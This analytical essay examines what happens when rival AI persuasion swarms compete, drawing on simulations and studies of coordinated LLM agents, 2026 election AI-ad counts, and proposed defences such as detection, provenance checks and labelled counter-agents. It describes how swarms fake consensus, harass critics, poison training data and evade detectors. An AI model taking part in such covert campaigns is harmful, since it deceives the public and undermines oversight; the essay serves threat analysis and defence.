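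The difference between the studies that matters most for real swarms is probably who sees each side's messages. In *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks*, agents near a persuader start on its side and can see its posts more reliably, which could help keep two camps apart. Nasim and Fay deliver messages at random, so everyone is exposed to both sides. Swarm operators would choose their audiences, but neither study tests two equal-budget campaigns that each concentrate on their own supporters.

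## What the 2026 warning about AI swarms assumes about rivals

In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder and colleagues mostly describe one swarm acting on a public that has no swarm on its side. They discuss rivalry in a single passage, where they give two reasons why pro-social swarms could not simply counter malicious ones. The first is that social media often rewards outrage, fear and group identity, which helps manipulators more than it helps civil argument. The second is that a well-meaning operator cannot ethically use the deception and impersonation that make malicious swarms effective.

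Both reasons assume that an honest swarm is competing with a dishonest one. Two dishonest swarms would have neither handicap, so they could be much more evenly matched. An equal rival would reduce some of the dangers the article describes and make others worse.

### Seven dangers with an equal rival

| Danger | Effect of an equal rival | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Shifting the average view | Subtracts from it | Evidence from human campaigns and simulations |
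| Faking consensus | Subtracts from a false majority, but can create a false even split | Inference |
| Splitting shared reality | Adds to it if each side addresses its own supporters, subtracts if everyone hears both | Models and experiments with single AI persuaders |
| Harassment | Adds to it | Inference |
| Discouraging or mobilizing voters | Subtracts from the effect on the result, but can add to the number who stay at home | Partly evidence from human campaigns |
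| Polluting AI training data | May subtract from the slant, but adds to the fabricated text | Inference |
| Eroding trust | Adds to it | Mostly inference |

The evidence that rivals cancel out is strongest for their effect on the average view. Equal amounts of television advertising largely offset each other, and so did equally strong frames and the equal-budget campaigns on some of Nasim and Fay's contested claims. But a rival does not always return opinion to where it would have been without either campaign. In the voter model, equal campaigns erode even a large majority.

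**Faking consensus** works because people judge what is normal or true partly by what others seem to think. Suppose 95 of the 100 real users in a discussion support vaccination. If a swarm adds 1,000 accounts that oppose it, apparent support falls to 9 percent. If a rival swarm then adds 1,000 accounts that support it, apparent support rises to 52 percent. The second swarm removes the false majority, but real users who nearly all agree now appear to be almost evenly split.

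The rival swarm also lowers the share of accounts with an independent opinion, from 9 to 5 percent in the example. This matters because, as Schroeder and colleagues point out, a crowd's combined judgement can beat an expert's only if its members judge independently.

To **split shared reality**, a swarm would tell each community a different story in that community's own language and keep the communities apart. One operator can attempt this without a rival, as the Internet Research Agency did. Whether a rival adds to the split depends on which audience it addresses. Costello and colleagues' AI drove two halves of a group apart by arguing a different side to each, whereas an AI that addresses its opponents' supporters tends to bring the camps closer. Swarms that tailor messages to each community seem more likely to drive them apart.

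Several rivals already run persuasion campaigns in Mali, though these are not autonomous swarms. In their later paper on Mali and Ethiopia, Schroeder and colleagues describe competing accounts of the Malian war from the state's forces, Tuareg-led movements, the jihadist group JNIM, and foreign governments and contractors. They expect AI to intensify factional identities there and possibly to incite violence, and they do not treat the competition as a safeguard.

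**Harassment** by rival swarms would target different people, so abusing one side's journalists would not protect the other side's. Thousands of AI personas could adapt their abuse to a target's replies and pass for spontaneous critics. The target might leave public life before anyone identified the campaign.

In an invented example, a country has 40 commentators on each side of a dispute and 20 moderates. Each swarm drives out a fifth of its opponents and a fifth of the moderates who remain. That leaves 32 commentators per side and about 13 moderates. The two sides are still equal, but the debate has lost almost a quarter of its participants, including more than a third of the moderates. Fear of retaliation might restrain both operators, but only if victims could identify the attacker.

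Rival campaigns can change turnout without changing the result. In the large 2020 advertising experiment, the ads raised turnout by an estimated 0.4 points on the side they favoured and lowered it by an estimated 0.3 points on the other. If a rival campaign had the same effects in favour of the other side, and the effects simply added up, turnout would rise by 0.1 points in both camps. If each campaign only discouraged its opponents, turnout would fall by 0.3 points in both. Neither case would change the balance between equal camps.

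Schroeder and colleagues also warn in the later paper that some campaigns aim to distract or exhaust people instead of persuading them. A second swarm would add to the volume of content people face, whichever side it supported.

**Polluting training data** means publishing text for AI companies' web crawlers to collect, so that future models repeat it. Schroeder and colleagues suspect the pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network of doing this because it duplicates articles across hundreds of websites that few people visit. Their later paper cites a finding that further training on Chinese state-coordinated media can make open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, more favourable to China's institutions and leaders.

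If a rival published the opposite material, a model trained on both might end up with less slant. But if one network invented evidence that the army committed a massacre and the other invented evidence that rebels did, the model could present the two fabrications as the two serious accounts. No study seems to have tested opposed campaigns like these.

A second swarm would probably damage trust more than anything else. Some operators may even welcome exposure, since news of manipulation can confuse people as much as the manipulation itself. People can also discredit a real person by calling them a bot, and with two swarms, each side can back up that accusation by pointing to real bots on the other side.

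Schroeder and colleagues expect many people to respond by retreating to private groups. These groups can be more civil and offer more context, but their members may hear less from the other side. In most of the models, equal campaigns divide a population when people hear less from the other side. Other people may turn to professional journalism, which could make them harder for either swarm to reach.

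The article also describes a scenario in which swarms undermine electoral commissions and courts until people accept a postponed election or a rejected result. Rivalry offers little protection here because one of two partisan swarms will always have backed the loser, so at least one operator has a motive to attack the result after every election.

### How equal the rivals are likely to be

Access to a model is becoming less of an obstacle. The later paper by Schroeder and colleagues cites experiments in which small models on ordinary hardware wrote short political messages in the voices of different personas. These experiments do not establish the cost of a whole campaign, which also needs accounts, an audience and people who understand local politics. Schroeder and colleagues expect governments and their domestic challengers to be the most immediate users in African conflicts, with foreign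 powers running their own campaigns or supporting local partners.

Governments have advantages over their opponents that equal budgets wouldn't remove. Ethiopia's government already organizes a "media army" along with paid activists and influencers, and could add AI to it. Governments can also block a platform where they are losing, which their opponents can't do. In Uganda, Facebook suspended government-linked accounts for coordinated inauthentic behaviour around the 2021 election, and the authorities then blocked access to Facebook.

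Language also makes rivals unequal. Models have less data in many African languages, so they write less convincingly in them, which limits autonomous campaigns. The same lack of data weakens automated moderation and fact-checking. A side with local writers could produce convincing text and still benefit from the weaker moderation and fact-checking.

Two well-funded rivals can adopt AI unevenly, as they did in the 2026 US midterm elections. Republican-affiliated groups were behind 90 percent of the AI-generated ads, according to a count by the journalism institute Poynter (cited in Deck, 2026, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*). Total spending on these ads was more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure.

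An earlier count was similar. The Wesleyan Media Project, a research group that tracks political advertising, had found 220 such videos by October 11, according to Rogelberg (2026), *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*. Republicans accounted for 81 percent of the ads and 88 percent of the spending. In May, when the group had found only 33, the Republican or conservative share was 70 percent and the Democratic or liberal share was 18 percent, according to its *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion*.

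These counts are incomplete. The Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) explains that the group looked for AI disclaimers, visible signs of AI and news reports about AI ads. That method will find a notorious deepfake more easily than an ad whose script came from a chatbot. The counts also cover advertisements, not swarms, and a party that makes few ads with AI can still buy as many ordinary ads as its rival.

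The gap is much smaller for other uses. Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026) cites a survey in which 64 percent of Republican political consultants and 49 percent of Democratic ones used AI daily. The Democratic National Committee barred its staff from using ChatGPT and Claude but allowed Gemini. One Republican operative expected AI agents to telephone voters and try to persuade them. Such agents would resemble a swarm more than videos do.

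Travis Ridout, who co-directs the Wesleyan project, attributes the difference in ads to Republicans' more favourable view of AI. A Democratic campaign may therefore lose more goodwill among its own voters by running the same ad. Some operatives told Axios that deepfakes could backfire on any campaign, so the side with more AI ads does not necessarily have more influence.

Even a side that catches up later may not become equal. Swarm accounts can spend months earning a community's trust, and a newcomer can't build that history quickly. In the naming game, an established majority can also survive when both sides have committed minorities of the same size. But starting late has some advantages, because early messages fade and a latecomer can study its rival's arguments.

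Finally, the companies that build models can unintentionally favor one side of a contest. In Nasim and Fay's simulation, a model's refusal to argue against a vaccine helped the accurate side, but on a question of values, the same kind of refusal could suppress one of two legitimate positions. It would also restrict only operators who use that company's model.

### Two simulations without a rival

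Two recent simulations resemble the swarms in the warning more closely than most do, because their campaign agents coordinate with one another, but neither simulation includes a rival campaign.

In the larger one, Olejnik, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *IO Factory*, placed 10,000 simulated civilians on an imitation social network and added 1,000 campaign agents with a hidden manager. They compared each run with a matched run without the campaign, and repeated the comparison 13 times for each of two designs. Civilians' attitudes ran from 0 to 10. The table shows the results, including the final dispersion of attitudes.

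| Campaign's goal | Extra shift toward the goal | Dispersion without the campaign | Dispersion with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise trust in Russia and support for eating insects | 0.13 on each | 1.91 | 2.00 |
| Lower trust in public institutions | 0.34 | 3.87 | 4.71 |

The shifts in the average were small, but the campaign against public institutions raised dispersion by 22 percent. A single campaign can therefore widen the spread of opinion in this simulation, whereas every campaign in Nasim and Fay's narrowed it. The difference may be due to *IO Factory* giving civilians different levels of trust and susceptibility, so the same posts move some much further than others.

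A language model judges each post these civilians see, and a fixed formula converts that judgement into a change in their attitude. Olejnik and colleagues stress that the results are not estimates of real persuasion. They also ran the system once with 100,000 civilians and 10,000 campaign agents, but only to show that it works at that size. They leave counter-campaigns to future work.

The second simulation, from the University of Southern California and partner universities, examines how agents coordinate. In *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025) had 10 agents promote a candidate and a hashtag to 40 ordinary simulated users, half of them sympathetic. In one version, the campaign agents knew only their goal. In another, they also knew who their teammates were, and in a third, they also held regular strategy discussions.

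Knowing their teammates was almost enough by itself for the agents to coordinate. It raised the share of their reposts that went to teammates' posts from 82 to 96 percent, and the share was 94 percent with discussions. As coordination increased, ordinary users' reposts rose from 0.75 to 1.19 per campaign post, but the campaign's audience did not become more diverse. Sympathetic users took up the hashtag sooner than opponents did, usually after seeing no more than ten campaign posts.

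If the same thing happened when rival swarms competed, each swarm would probably activate its own side first. But the simulation had only 50 agents, its unsympathetic users had no campaign of their own, and Orlando and colleagues note that using a hashtag does not mean endorsing it.

### Defences against one swarm or two

Schroeder and colleagues first propose constant detection, with public audits. Platforms would look for groups of accounts whose behaviour is too coordinated to be independent. Nobody would have to decide what is true, and the same test would apply to both sides. But genuine protest movements also post in bursts, and swarms could learn to imitate them. Platforms may also be reluctant to look for fake accounts, which inflate the engagement figures that bring in revenue. Schroeder and colleagues therefore suggest financial pressure, such as removing non-compliant platforms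 from app stores, but warn that governments could abuse detection mandates.

Imperfect detection can also give one swarm an advantage. Suppose two swarms have 1,000 accounts each, and a detector removes 60 percent of the clumsier swarm's accounts and 20 percent of the more skilful one's. That leaves 400 accounts against 800. In the voter model, public opinion would shift from an even split to two to one in favour of the swarm that hides better.

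**Stress tests** would use simulated swarms to find a detector's weaknesses before real attackers do. Defenders can't see inside an opponent's swarm, so simulation may be their best view of future tactics. But the results depend on how realistic the simulated behaviour is. A detector tested against one campaign might miss two that argue with each other, since their exchanges could look like ordinary debate. Schroeder and colleagues also want leading AI companies to submit their models to standard tests of persuasiveness.

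Stronger **provenance**, meaning better proof of who is behind an account, would make large numbers of fake accounts expensive for both sides. It could also exclude people without identity documents and endanger dissidents. The later paper cites evidence from Egypt that opponents of the regime left personal information off their accounts to reduce the risk of repression. Verified accounts that remain anonymous to the public would lessen this risk, though attackers could still hijack them. Verification also wouldn't stop real supporters from posting what an AI has written for them.

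**User-side filters**, which Schroeder and colleagues call "AI shields", would label posts that probably come from a swarm and let people hide them. Each user's own device could score the posts, which protects privacy and leaves the choice to the user. But swarms could file false reports to protect their own propaganda and get real opponents hidden. Rival swarms would have reason to do this to each other's human supporters, so each camp could end up seeing even less of the other.

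An **AI Influence Observatory** would connect universities, civil-society groups and international bodies. It would set common standards of evidence and publish verified incident reports that regulators could act on. This would be especially useful when two swarms compete, because no single company may be able to see both. But the observatory would depend on others for data and enforcement, and each report of a swarm might further reduce people's trust in what they read online.

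Counter-swarms are the most controversial idea. Schroeder and colleagues accept only a restricted version, in which openly labelled agents correct false claims and warn targeted communities. They call this perhaps the most perilous of their proposals, because a government could use such agents to suppress dissent or help incumbents. They ask for independent oversight, public criteria for what counts as manipulation, and a small number of precise messages, since a flood of corrections could itself drown out human voices.

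The 2026 warning would limit defensive agents to cases where someone has verified manipulation, but it also suggests using them in advance to prepare communities for a coming campaign. Before the campaign starts there is nothing to verify, so an official could justify almost any message as preparation.

The best evidence for labelled counter-agents is the experiment on COVID-19 claims. Far fewer people abandoned a correct answer when a second AI adviser defended it. But those people heard both advisers, and the questions had right answers. Corrections might achieve much less if they never reach the swarm's audience or if the dispute is about values.

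Schroeder and colleagues do not propose covert counter-swarms. A covert counter-swarm could quickly offset a rival's effect on average opinion, but it would add more fake voices and give people another reason to distrust one another. It would also add to the harassment if it copied all of its rival's methods. On balance, the case for labelled agents is much stronger, provided they address factual claims and can reach the same people as the original campaign.

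### Why a monitor of average opinion would miss the contest

*IO Factory* mainly measures how much further the average moves with a campaign than in a matched run without one. This works for a single campaign but would show no effect for two that cancel out. This follows from the simulation's formula, which makes each person's shift proportional to their trust in the source.

Suppose Anna and Ben both start at 5 on the scale from 0 to 10. Anna's trust is 0.8 in the accounts that argue for a policy and 0.2 in those that argue against it. Ben's trust is the reverse. Each sees 20 different posts from each side, and every post moves them by 0.1 times their trust in its source.

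| | Pull from supporters | Pull from opponents | Final attitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | +1.6 | −0.4 | 6.2 |
| Ben | +0.4 | −1.6 | 3.8 |
| Average | +1.0 | −1.0 | 5.0 |

The average is still 5, so a monitor that tracks only the average would show no effect from 80 campaign messages. But the variance has risen from 0 to 1.44, and Anna and Ben, who used to agree, are now 2.4 points apart. If platforms then removed only the opposing swarm, the average would start to rise, and the monitor might register the rise as a new campaign even though the remaining swarm had been active all along.

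Detecting a balanced contest therefore requires measuring at least the spread of opinion and the average opinion in each community. An observatory could also estimate how many coordinated accounts each side has and how many people hear from both sides. With those two estimates, which an opinion survey alone would not provide, it could detect the contest before opinions have moved apart.
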